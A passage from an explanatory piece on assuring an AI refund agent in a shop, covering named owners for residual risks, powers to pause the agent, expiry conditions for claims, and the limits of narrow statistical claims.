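Even if the agent meets every threshold, someone has to accept the risks that the tests did not settle. The Department of Defense does not give this job to testers. They describe the system's limits and risks, and leaders remain accountable for using it. Richard and colleagues recommend assigning each remaining uncertainty to a named owner and stating what would end the claim. The shop's list might begin like this:

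| What remains uncertain | Owner | What ends or reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whether real requests still match the usage profile | Head of customer service | More than 10 per cent of requests are unusual |
| Whether the payment service still behaves as it did in the tests | Engineering manager | A different reply to one of the daily test calls |
| How the agent responds to dishonest messages | Fraud manager | Any payment that a customer obtained by deception |

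Each owner needs the power to pause the agent. The expiry condition does little good if the engineering manager sees that the payment service has changed but needs a week to get permission to stop refunds. The shop can also agree in advance on small changes that don't end the claim, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a message that only customers see. Richard and colleagues cite similar change plans for medical devices.

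### Whether narrow claims tell a manager enough

Narrow claims with many conditions are more useful to a manager deciding whether to use the agent than the claim that "the agent is safe". Her decision is about a particular agent in her shop over the next few months, and the narrow claims give her figures for that. At 500 requests a day, she should plan for up to 25 wrong decisions a day, although 14 or 15 is more likely. She can use these figures to work out how many staff she needs to handle complaints and whether the savings are worth it.

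The objection is right that separate claims don't add up to a judgement of the whole system, because they may all be true and still miss a serious failure. The manager therefore also needs a list of what the claims leave out, such as messages designed to deceive the agent. She also can't be as confident in ten claims together as in each one alone. If each has 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50 per cent. The testers can require higher confidence for each claim, but this takes more runs.

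A full assurance case also takes time to write and maintain, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that it can be difficult to judge how much overall confidence to place in one. For a shop whose refunds are capped at $500, a few pages may be enough. The manager could approve the agent for requests in English until 1 March, have staff continue to handle those in Spanish, and ask the testers for a separate failure rate in Spanish before she decides whether to extend the approval.
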